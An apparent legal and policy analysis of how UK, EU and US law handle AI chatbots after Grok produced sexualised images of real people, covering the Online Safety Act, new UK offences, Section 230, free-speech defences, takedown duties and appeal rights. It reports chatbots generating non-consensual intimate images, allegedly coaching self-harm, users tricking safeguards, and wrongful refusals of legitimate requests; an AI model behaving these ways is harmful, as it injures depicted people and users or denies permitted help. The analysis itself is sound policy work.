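Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA). Parliament passed it nearly a year after ChatGPT's release but designed it mainly for older kinds of service. It regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and user-to-user services, where people can see what other users share.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It wanted to know whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of the images spreading, and whether it had removed them quickly. On 3 February, Ofcom explained why it was not also investigating xAI over images that people created in the standalone Grok app. A chatbot falls outside the OSA altogether if it meets three tests:

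- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

A homework helper that answers only from its training would meet all three. An app where users publish chatbot characters for others to talk to would fail the first. ChatGPT fails the second when it searches the web, and Grok fails the third because xAI's terms allow some pornography.

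Even when the OSA applies to a chatbot, it may not cover most of the chatbot's output. It generally covers an image that the chatbot creates without searching the internet only if users can share the image with other users of the chatbot, or if the image is pornographic. If the image is pornographic, the company's duty is to keep children from seeing it.

Ofcom could therefore pursue X over a picture on the network, but not xAI for creating an identical picture in the app. If the man in the photograph example had used the app and kept the result to himself, Ofcom would have had no power to act for his colleague.

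Digital Policy Alert (2026) summarises Ofcom's statement too broadly, as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. However, age checks protect only the people who might see an image, not the person depicted in it.

The government called this gap a loophole. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the Act's basic design, because lawmakers built the whole Act around the spread of content. Content counts as user-generated only if another user may encounter it. When a service assesses its risks, it has to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread, which makes little sense for a private chat. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's web searches fit the Act's definition of search results, which requires "a search request made by the user",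 because a chatbot often searches without the user asking it to.

Ofcom had taken a broader view in a letter of November 2024, telling companies that anything produced by chatbots that users build and share was user-generated content under the Act. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because a reply that stays between one person and a chatbot never reaches another user. Ofcom's 2026 statement is closer to Rei-Anderson's reading.

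### The inquiries up to December 2026

In February and March 2026, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This let Ofcom see how the service behaved in practice instead of relying only on X's answers to its legal demands for information.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public record of the case, shows that the investigation was still open in mid-October. Ofcom had identified that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom stopped examining the child-protection duties, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It said the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

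Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision, and X would have the right to respond to one before Ofcom made a final decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, X reported that it was reviewing complaints about hate and terrorist material faster, but it did so under a separate agreement, so the report isn't evidence that X has become better at removing intimate images.

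The pace of enforcement is a problem when images can spread within hours. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in his letter *Online Safety Act* that even an interim court order to disrupt a service takes about as much evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom order interim action itself in urgent cases, with suitable limits. That power could have mattered in January, though it would have had to cover the generator as well as the network.

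The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering both the development and the use of Grok. It is examining whether the companies handled personal data lawfully and had safeguards against generating harmful altered images from it. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so data-protection law can apply when Grok alters the picture, whether or not anyone posts the result. That law fits image generation much better than the OSA does, but it protects people whose data a company uses, so it would be little help against an abusive image of an invented child.

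The European Commission opened its inquiry under the DSA on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had published three yearly reports on its systemic risks without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform as a low risk. X's discussion of protecting minors focused on checking ages and limiting what children could see, which is a different problem from adults making sexual images of children.

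Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", and that X had to assess it either way. Vermeulen and Lemoine used the same phrase to argue that ChatGPT's ordinary chat function falls within the DSA. The argument is stronger for Grok, because Grok has an account on X and people used it to create and share images there. If the Commission agrees, very large platforms will find it harder to leave their own AI tools out of their risk reports.

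Vergnolle also questions whether the EU needed its new ban on tools for making sexual images when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. She is right that a new rule won't help without enforcement, but the ban also applies to undressing apps that have no social network of their own, which the DSA's risk duties don't cover.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The UK government's first step was to bring into force, in February 2026, an offence that Parliament had created in 2025. The law makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the Grok controversy. The offence applies to the person who asks for the image, even if they never show it to anyone.

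Ten days later, DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties" in the OSA. The resulting Act, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers the power to impose those duties on chatbots through regulations rather than imposing them itself.

According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, ministers can use the power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences, the OSA's term for the most serious offences. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. In June 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* concluded that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots,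 so the new duties still depended on regulations at that point.

Rei-Anderson warned in February that simply extending the OSA would work badly. Companies might monitor private conversations to find illegal content, and a site that hosts thousands of downloadable models could hardly assess each one. The privacy risk is real, but one existing duty fits generation better than he suggests. Services under the OSA must manage the risk of people using them to commit priority offences. Two ministers have confirmed a plan to give priority status to the offences of creating and requesting intimate images without consent (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). If ministers extended this duty to chatbots, a provider would have to reduce the risk of people using its system to create such images, even if nobody shared them.

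The Act also creates offences for those who make or supply image generators, but law firms' descriptions of them conflict. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists an offence of developing or making available a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and Wiggin also describes one. Osborne Clarke's overview does not mention this offence, and the Act's two sections on image generators do not contain it.

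The two firms may have had in mind an amendment that the House of Lords approved on 18 March. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the amendment would have criminalised supplying a chatbot that produced, for example, material promoting terrorism. The government was expected to oppose it because it preferred to extend the OSA. On 11 June, six weeks after the bill became law, RPC still described the amendment as pending.

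Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of intimate images. The "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. A company can't avoid liability by calling its product a general photo editor, because the test is what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. It has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who agreed to the offence can also be guilty.

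This puts more of the burden on the company than the EU's ban does, because the company has to prove its safeguards were good enough. Regulations brought section 99 into force on 29 June 2026, too late to cover the images Grok made in January. If Grok made a similar wave of images now, prosecutors would still have to show that xAI supplied it "for use" as such a generator. That would be easier if xAI had known about the misuse and left the feature running.

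Section 72 of the Act covers generators of child sexual abuse images and sets a maximum sentence of five years. Possession alone is an offence. Section 99, which covers intimate-image generators, does not make possession an offence, although Osborne Clarke's summary suggests that it does. Someone who possesses or supplies a child sexual abuse image generator has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Having taken reasonable steps is not a defence.

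The offence covers things made or adapted "for use" in creating abuse images, and its main target is models optimised for that purpose. A general chatbot with weak safeguards fits this description less easily. As of late July 2026, Section 72 had no start date.

Both sections include an exemption much like those in platform law. A company that stores a generator uploaded by a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. That answers part of Rei-Anderson's concern about sites that host models, at least for criminal liability. The exemption wouldn't protect xAI, because Grok is the company's own product rather than a user's upload.

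The Act's third measure requires platforms' systems to take down intimate images shared without consent as soon as reasonably practical, and within 48 hours of a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The US Take It Down Act has a similar time limit. The British duty also applies to search services, which must stop people from finding a reported image through their results.

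Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records wording from shortly before the bill became law, which required "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported material. The duty is to run a proportionate system, so one late removal would not necessarily breach it. But a company commits a crime if Ofcom formally orders it to meet a requirement on intimate images and it fails to comply.

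The Act also provides for trusted organisations that can report images, and for a register of known intimate images that platforms could be required to block. A register might spare victims from having to find and report every copy themselves.

| What happens | Duties under the OSA in January 2026 | What the 2026 Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| The standalone Grok app makes a sexual image of a real adult | None to prevent it; age checks if it is pornographic | A possible offence by the supplier; a power to extend the OSA to chatbots |
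| The image appears on X | X must reduce the risk and remove the image swiftly once aware of it | Removal within 48 hours of a report |
| Someone copies it to another network | The other network has the same duties | The same time limit; perhaps a match against the register |

Ofcom was also tightening its rules for networks. On 9 September, it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

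### How platforms treat AI-generated content

X is one of several social networks with their own generator. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular social media platforms. It analysed the passages about AI-generated content in 2,518 web pages, collected between April and June 2025, about half a year before the Grok scandal. The study could not show how well platforms enforced what they had published.

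Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content. Twenty-five of these applied their existing rules on matters such as harassment and child abuse, and 18 had rules on disclosing or labelling AI material. Gao and colleagues observe that this approach makes the users who create and post the content responsible for it, rather than the AI system that made it. That is reasonable when the generator belongs to someone else, but much less convincing when the platform supplied it.

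The researchers found that 17 platforms offered their own AI tools and that 14 described safeguards for the tools' output. They interpret this as a sign that platforms see themselves as co-producers. But Pinterest's terms for business users make the user "solely responsible" for checking whether an output is accurate and suitable to publish. Such a term may settle who pays in a dispute between the company and the user, but it doesn't remove the company's own duties under the OSA or the DSA. LinkedIn and TikTok have a better arrangement, because they run another safety check when a user decides to post the tool's output.

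Only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when they discussed moderating AI-generated content, and neither explained how it would handle one. The other platforms may still accept these appeals, since their general procedures usually cover AI material. The gap is clearer for mistaken labels, because thirteen platforms automatically labelled content as AI-made but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people contest a wrong label. A photographer whose real picture carries an "AI" label could lose readers' trust and, on most of these platforms, would have no published way to get the label corrected.

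### Removing copies and stopping generation

Even a fast removal rule leaves many prohibited images online if the generator keeps producing them. Suppose a chatbot adds 1,000 prohibited images a day to a network. The people in them take an average of five days to find and report each image, and the network then takes the full 48 hours it is allowed to remove it. Each image is online for an average of seven days, so about 7,000 are online at any moment.

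| Change | New images a day | Days online | Images online at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 |
| The network removes each image as soon as someone reports it | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| The generator blocks 90 per cent of them | 100 | 7 | 700 |
| Both | 100 | 5 | 500 |

Removal is slow here because the 48-hour limit covers only two of the seven days. The other five depend on how soon somebody notices the image, and a victim may not use the network. Reporting systems can also fail. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X that found its user reports inadequate for dealing with intimate deepfakes.

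Blocking at the generator does not remove images that already exist, so the people in the 23,000 images Grok had made still needed X and other networks to find and remove the copies. Some users will also switch to another generator when one blocks their requests. The OSA's duties on X are therefore still necessary, but in January 2026 Ofcom had no matching power over the standalone Grok app, where users could generate the same images.

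When one group runs both services, it should have to meet both duties in full. X can't treat an image as purely a user's post if its sister company's model made it, and xAI can't leave the problem to X's moderators. The user who asked for the image is also responsible, and may be committing a crime in the UK under a law in force since February 2026, but that doesn't excuse either company.

Running both services also gives the group options that separate companies lack. It can check an image again between generation and posting, as TikTok does. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of each image its model makes on the network. If one proves illegal, it can then remove every exact copy there without waiting for more reports. When X takes down an image that Grok made, xAI can find the request that got past its safeguards and fix the weakness the same day. An independent network would first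 have to work out which company's generator made the image.

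## What do US immunity and free-speech law allow?

British and EU regulators could investigate Grok's images without deciding whether an AI output counts as speech. In the United States, an AI company can raise two defences against a lawsuit or a new law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment limits how far lawmakers and courts can restrict speech. Judges developed both defences with human speakers in mind, and few have ruled on what a chatbot writes.

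### How Section 230 works

Section 230's central rule, which Reason quotes in full, is that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

A court therefore has to decide who created the material. If a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta, which owns Facebook. If Meta helped to write the defamatory claim, it loses its immunity for that claim, even though the man wrote part of it. But a service can correct spelling or supply an empty text box and stay immune, because courts generally ask whether it contributed to what makes the material unlawful.

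Another part of Section 230 protects good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable material. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes Ryan v. X Corp., in which a federal court in California ruled in December 2024 that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts.

Unlike the DSA, which gives hosts duties as well as protection, Section 230 can protect a service that ignores every complaint.

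### Four kinds of output

Suppose people read a false claim online that a dentist lost her licence for fraud. Whether she can sue an AI company or a social network depends on how the claim got there.

| Source of the false claim | Likely position under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot made it up in its own answer | The chatbot's maker is probably not immune |
| A chatbot quoted a web page word for word | The maker is probably immune for the quotation |
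| A chatbot accurately summarised a page that made the claim | Unsettled |
| A chatbot added the claim while summarising a different page | The maker is probably not immune |
| A user wrote a post with a chatbot and published it on another company's network | The network is probably immune; the chatbot's maker may not be |
| A network's own AI tool added the claim to a user's post | The network may not be immune |

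The case against immunity is strongest for a chatbot's own answers. Reason reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law does not protect them. Fortune (2025) quotes another commentator as saying the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", but he added that no court had settled the issue.

In Reason's article, the law professor Eric Goldman describes the model and the user as co-creators, and the legal scholar Jess Miers raises the problem of users who evade a company's safeguards. Co-creation alone doesn't help the company much, because partial responsibility for the content is enough to lose immunity. But the company has a much better argument for immunity if a user tricks its chatbot into repeating a defamatory sentence that the user wrote, because the unlawful part came from the user.

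A radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but instead won under ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. Because OpenAI won on those grounds, the case gives other companies no precedent on immunity.

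A word-for-word quotation is closer to what courts have protected. In 2019, two federal appeals courts held that services kept their immunity when their algorithms recommended other people's material. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in 2024, holding that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Under that ruling, even a chatbot's choice of which page to quote could count as the company's own act.

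Section 230 is harder to apply to AI summaries, because the model writes the words but may take every fact from someone else. Crowell & Moring considers it an open question whether the immunity covers them. According to Techdirt, a Munich court applying German law issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI summaries falsely tied two publishers to scams, a connection that none of the linked pages made. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. A Section 230 defense would probably fail on those facts, because Google's model supplied the false claim.

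The most relevant US rulings concern posts that users made with AI. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two suits over Facebook advertisements that promoted Chinese penny stocks as part of a fraud. In March 2026, the court in Bouck v. Meta rejected Meta's immunity defence because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' wording. In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained mainly about how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the defence succeeded. The Bouck plaintiffs still lost in June, when the court decided that federal securities law barred their claims.

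Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that Bouck was wrong on immunity because a generative tool depends on the user's input and works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. This fairly describes a tool that resizes pictures, but it is less convincing for one that writes sales claims, since that tool may add a false promise the advertiser never typed.

Grok combines several of these situations. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses users who ask Grok whether a viral video on X is genuine. X has a strong claim to immunity for a fake video that a user posted, but a much weaker one for Grok's answer if it wrongly calls the video real.

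A company that is denied immunity early in a case may have to wait years to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, explains that in August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to hear Meta's immediate appeal of such a denial. She objects that services will have to fight long, expensive lawsuits over users' speech. AI companies in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, will face the same delay, and the expense may push them to settle before any higher court decides whether they are immune.

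Congress could decide whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude it, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill.

### Whose speech is an output?

An AI company without immunity can still argue that the First Amendment protects its outputs. In the leading case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers compared the suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference".

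On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", according to Legal Newsline, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She left open the possibility of ruling differently later. She also allowed the product-liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

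The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the company got a final answer. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* concludes that the main First Amendment questions remain unresolved. Three positions are still possible.

One argument is that outputs are the company's speech. Developers choose the training data and decide what tone the model should take and what it should refuse, much as an editor sets a newspaper's policy. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether that reasoning applies when an AI system decides for itself what counts as hateful. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Judge Conway had relied too heavily on Barrett's opinion and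 ignored "the expressive nature of AI output".

The argument works better for a company's general policies than for particular answers. People clearly make a choice when they train a model never to write election propaganda, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that a character sent to Garcia's son. A company that calls outputs its own speech also weakens its claim to Section 230 immunity, which covers only information from somebody else.

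Another argument relies on the user's right to receive information, which avoids the question of who is speaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require Americans to request delivery of foreign political mail, although the foreign senders had no clear First Amendment rights of their own. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that Conway accepted a version of this argument, letting the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

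The last position is that an output is no one's speech, because a model has no beliefs to express and no person chose the words. Many product-liability suits are strongest under this view, since a court can then treat a dangerous answer like a faulty brake. Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, warns that adopting this view would deter companies from developing generative AI. The danger to users seems greater, because if outputs had no protection, the First Amendment would not stop a state from forbidding chatbots to criticise its governor.

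The user's right to receive information seems the best starting point, because it protects an answer about the governor without assuming that a machine has opinions. That right doesn't make companies immune from lawsuits, since the First Amendment has long allowed liability for defamation and fraud and doesn't protect child sexual abuse material. A judge could therefore accept that outputs are speech and still let a case like Garcia's go to trial.

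Other courts may soon have to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI companies from liability for their chatbots' output. OpenAI is being sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026, a victim's widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

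### Design, warnings and content

Even if outputs are speech, some safety rules are much easier to defend than others. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that restricts speech based on its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* explains that under *intermediate scrutiny*, a more lenient test, a law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

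Courts often apply the lenient test to rules that require warnings. White & Case describe a ruling in which the court treated required disclosures about AI as probably commercial speech, which has less protection than political or artistic speech. Another federal court dismissed a challenge to a New York law that makes businesses tell customers when they use personal data to set prices. California's requirement that companion chatbots remind minors they are talking to an AI has a good chance of surviving on similar grounds.

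Design rules can also be "content neutral", meaning that they apply regardless of what the posts say. In November 2025, an appeals court found that this was probably true of a Florida law that keeps minors from certain "addictive" features of social media, though it agreed that the law probably affected protected expression. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the ruling. The court's reasoning could also apply to a limit on how many hours a chatbot may talk to a child.

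States can't escape strict scrutiny just by calling a law a design rule. A law that required developers to "design" models never to discuss abortion would still target a subject. It helps to ask whether an inspector would have to judge the chatbot's answers to find a violation. The inspector could verify a three-hour reminder or an age check without doing so, but would have to judge the answers to enforce a ban on misleading political claims. A duty to prevent content about suicide falls somewhere between these, because it names a subject but serves an interest that most judges would consider compelling, especially for children.

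Free-speech law also makes it harder to require AI services to answer users. The medical student whose anatomy picture was blocked has no First Amendment claim against the company, because the amendment restricts only the government. If a state copied China's 5 per cent limit on wrongful refusals, a company could object that the state was forcing it to speak. A rule requiring the company to publish its refusal rate would be easier to defend, though the company could still challenge it.

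A dispute in Minnesota shows how unpredictable this area of law is. The state's ban on "nudification", which took effect on 1 August 2026, is the first of its kind in the country, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000.

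xAI sued, arguing that the ban restricts protected speech, and the US Justice Department supported it. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes his finding that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in limiting such images. But Frank decided the matter mainly on xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

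The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, paused the law on 2 October while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. Appeals courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting a pause, so the order is a modestly good sign for xAI. It doesn't establish that the images are protected speech, and the court may have objected only to the law's wording. Masnick, who edits Techdirt and has no sympathy for nudification apps, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad".

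### The Take It Down Act

Congress has avoided some of these problems by regulating what happens after someone shares an image. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images and videos shared without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made forgeries. The removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

The National Law Review explains that a "covered platform" under the TAKE IT DOWN Act must serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for user-created content, such as messages, videos or games, or regularly publish, host or make available intimate images without consent. The Act excludes broadband and email providers but includes non-profit organisations, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

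A platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about. The FTC says in its guidance that people don't need an account to make a request, and that platforms can face penalties of $53,088 per violation. In the photograph example, the colleague could therefore send a request to the social network even if she had never joined it, and she would not have to report each identical copy there.

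An image generator doesn't automatically count as a covered platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If it delivers each picture privately to the person who requested it, it is hardly a forum for users' content, but a public gallery would make coverage much more likely. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* concludes that coverage depends on what a service lets its users do, whatever the company calls itself.

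The FTC reads "covered platform" broadly enough to include tools made to undress people in images. On 20 May 2026, the day after the duty took effect, it sent warning letters to 12 such tools, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). In its template for the letters, the FTC tells each recipient that staff have "reason to believe" it is a covered platform. The second condition supports this reading, since such a tool regularly makes these images available. But a warning letter is only the agency's opinion, and the same reasoning would be harder to apply to a general image service that blocks most attempts to make them.

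Under the Act, even a covered generator would only have to delete reported images stored on its servers, and would not have to refuse the next request. The Act therefore regulates content moderation and, like the UK's 48-hour rule, depends on someone reporting the image first.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act offers little protection against false removal requests. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a valid request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. These requirements discourage careless requests, but someone willing to lie can meet them all. The Act sets no specific penalty for false requests and has no equivalent of the counter-notice in US copyright law, which lets an uploader ask for removed material to be restored.

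Platforms have little reason to resist a doubtful removal request. According to Traverse Legal, a platform is generally not liable to the uploader if it reasonably believes that the image qualifies for removal. If a platform thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a reported image breaks the law, leaving it up carries an expected penalty of up to about $531, while removing it costs almost nothing. The FTC recommends telling the person who complained what happened, but its guidance doesn't mention telling the uploader. An adult performer whose lawful work is removed after a false report might have to rely on the platform's own appeal process, if it has one.

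### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are suing under consumer-protection laws, where claims depend less on whether outputs are speech. On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in separate state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had filed the first such suit in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected Florida's suit to become a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which harms they might prohibit.

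The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misleads the public about how well it tests for safety (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The deception claim is easier to fit within existing law, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own statements about its product and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. A state can prove deception by comparing OpenAI's promises with its test results, without establishing what kind of speech a chatbot produces.

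But a company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. The states' complaints about the answers themselves still raise the questions that Garcia left open. A settlement could achieve more than a ruling on deception. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI could set detailed rules for ChatGPT without a new statute.

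The eight suits are at an early stage. OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and wants policies that apply to every AI company. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits on topics such as suicide. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of its protections did not work as intended.

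## Should users and third parties have a right to review and appeal?

People harmed by a chatbot can sue its maker, but a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to reopen a suspended account or stop a chatbot from repeating a false claim. If people had a right to appeal to the company, that would usually be quicker.

The US Constitution gives users and third parties no right to have an AI company's decisions reviewed or to appeal them. It requires governments, not private companies, to follow fair procedures, known as *due process*, before they take away someone's liberty or property. A right to appeal a private company's decision has to come from a statute, such as the DSA, or from the company's contract with its users. Campaigners and scholars argue that a company with power over millions of people should treat them as fairly as a government must.

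Contracts are a weak basis for a right to review and appeal, because the company writes them, can change them, and can use them to take rights away. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes contracts that move legal disputes to automated decision-makers. It argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a calculation predicts they would be better off. The same objection would apply to terms of service in which users give up human review of a ban.

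### Which decisions might people appeal?

AI companies make several kinds of decisions about people. Some are much more harmful than others, and an appeal can't always undo the harm to the person.

| Decision | What the person loses | How long it lasts | What an appeal could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer or image | Minutes, unless the service blocks the whole topic | The answer, probably too late to be useful |
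| Switch to a more restricted model | Some of the answer's quality | One question or conversation | A better answer, if the user noticed the switch |
| Warning | Little at first, but it may count towards a ban | As long as it stays on record | A clean record |
| Ban | The account, saved work and future access | Months, or permanently | The account, and its contents if the company kept them |
| Treatment as a minor | Adult material and some features | Until the person proves their age | Full access |
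| Report to the police | Privacy, and perhaps liberty | Possibly years | The account and a correction to the police, but not the lost privacy |
| Rejection of a complaint from someone an output depicts or defames | Reputation, privacy or a job | As long as the system repeats the output | A block on future outputs, but no recall of past ones |

The same kind of decision can affect some people far more than others. A medical student who can't get an anatomy picture loses a few minutes, but a virologist whose questions all go to a weaker model may lose months of useful help. Appealing each answer separately would do her little good. She needs the less restricted version that some companies offer to vetted organisations, so an appeal would help her most if the company rejected her application for it.

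An adult whom the service wrongly treats as a minor can usually fix the mistake by proving their age, but they may have to hand over an identity document to do so. The opposite mistake will rarely lead to an appeal, since a child with an adult's access has no reason to complain.

Reporting a user to the police is the hardest decision to undo. If a company mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a real plan, it can later tell the police it was wrong, but officers may already have searched her home. The company also can't consult the user first, because that would give a genuine suspect time to destroy evidence. A second trained person must therefore read the whole conversation before the company reports it, and must do so quickly if someone's life may be in danger.

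### Weighing a refusal and a ban

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped someone's disability benefits. The Court decided that it did not, because "due process is flexible" and depends on the situation. Judges should weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how far additional procedure would reduce it;
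- the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

A hearing afterwards was enough in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where a claimant who won would receive all the missed payments.

The test doesn't bind companies, but lawmakers could use it to decide which appeals to require. In place of the government's interest, they would consider the company's costs and the danger to other people if a reviewer let a harmful user back in.

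As a rough calculation, a review is worth its cost if *erL* > *c* + (1 − *e*)*sH*. Here *e* is the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, *r* is the chance that a review corrects a wrong decision, and *L* is the loss that the correction remedies. The cost of the review is *c*, the chance that it reverses a correct decision is *s*, and the harm from such a reversal is *H*. Suppose reviewers cost $30 an hour and the other figures are as follows.

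| | Refusal | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed decisions that were wrong (*e*) | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Chance of correcting a wrong decision (*r*) | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Cost of one review (*c*) | $5 (10 minutes) | $30 (1 hour) |
| Chance of reversing a correct decision (*s*) | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Harm from such a reversal (*H*) | $100 | $1,000 |
| Smallest loss (*L*) that justifies a review | $15 | $600 |

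The figures for refusals are based on the assumption, generous to users, that half of the appealed refusals were wrong. Even so, few refusals would justify a human review, because most people can reword the question or try another service within minutes, and a ruling the next day is of almost no use to them.

The result is different for bans, even though the table assumes that only one in ten appealed bans was wrong. Someone who runs a small business through the account, or keeps two years of research notes in it, could easily lose more than $600. Someone who opened a free account yesterday would lose much less. The company can't tell in advance how much each user stands to lose, but users can, and those with little to lose mostly won't appeal.

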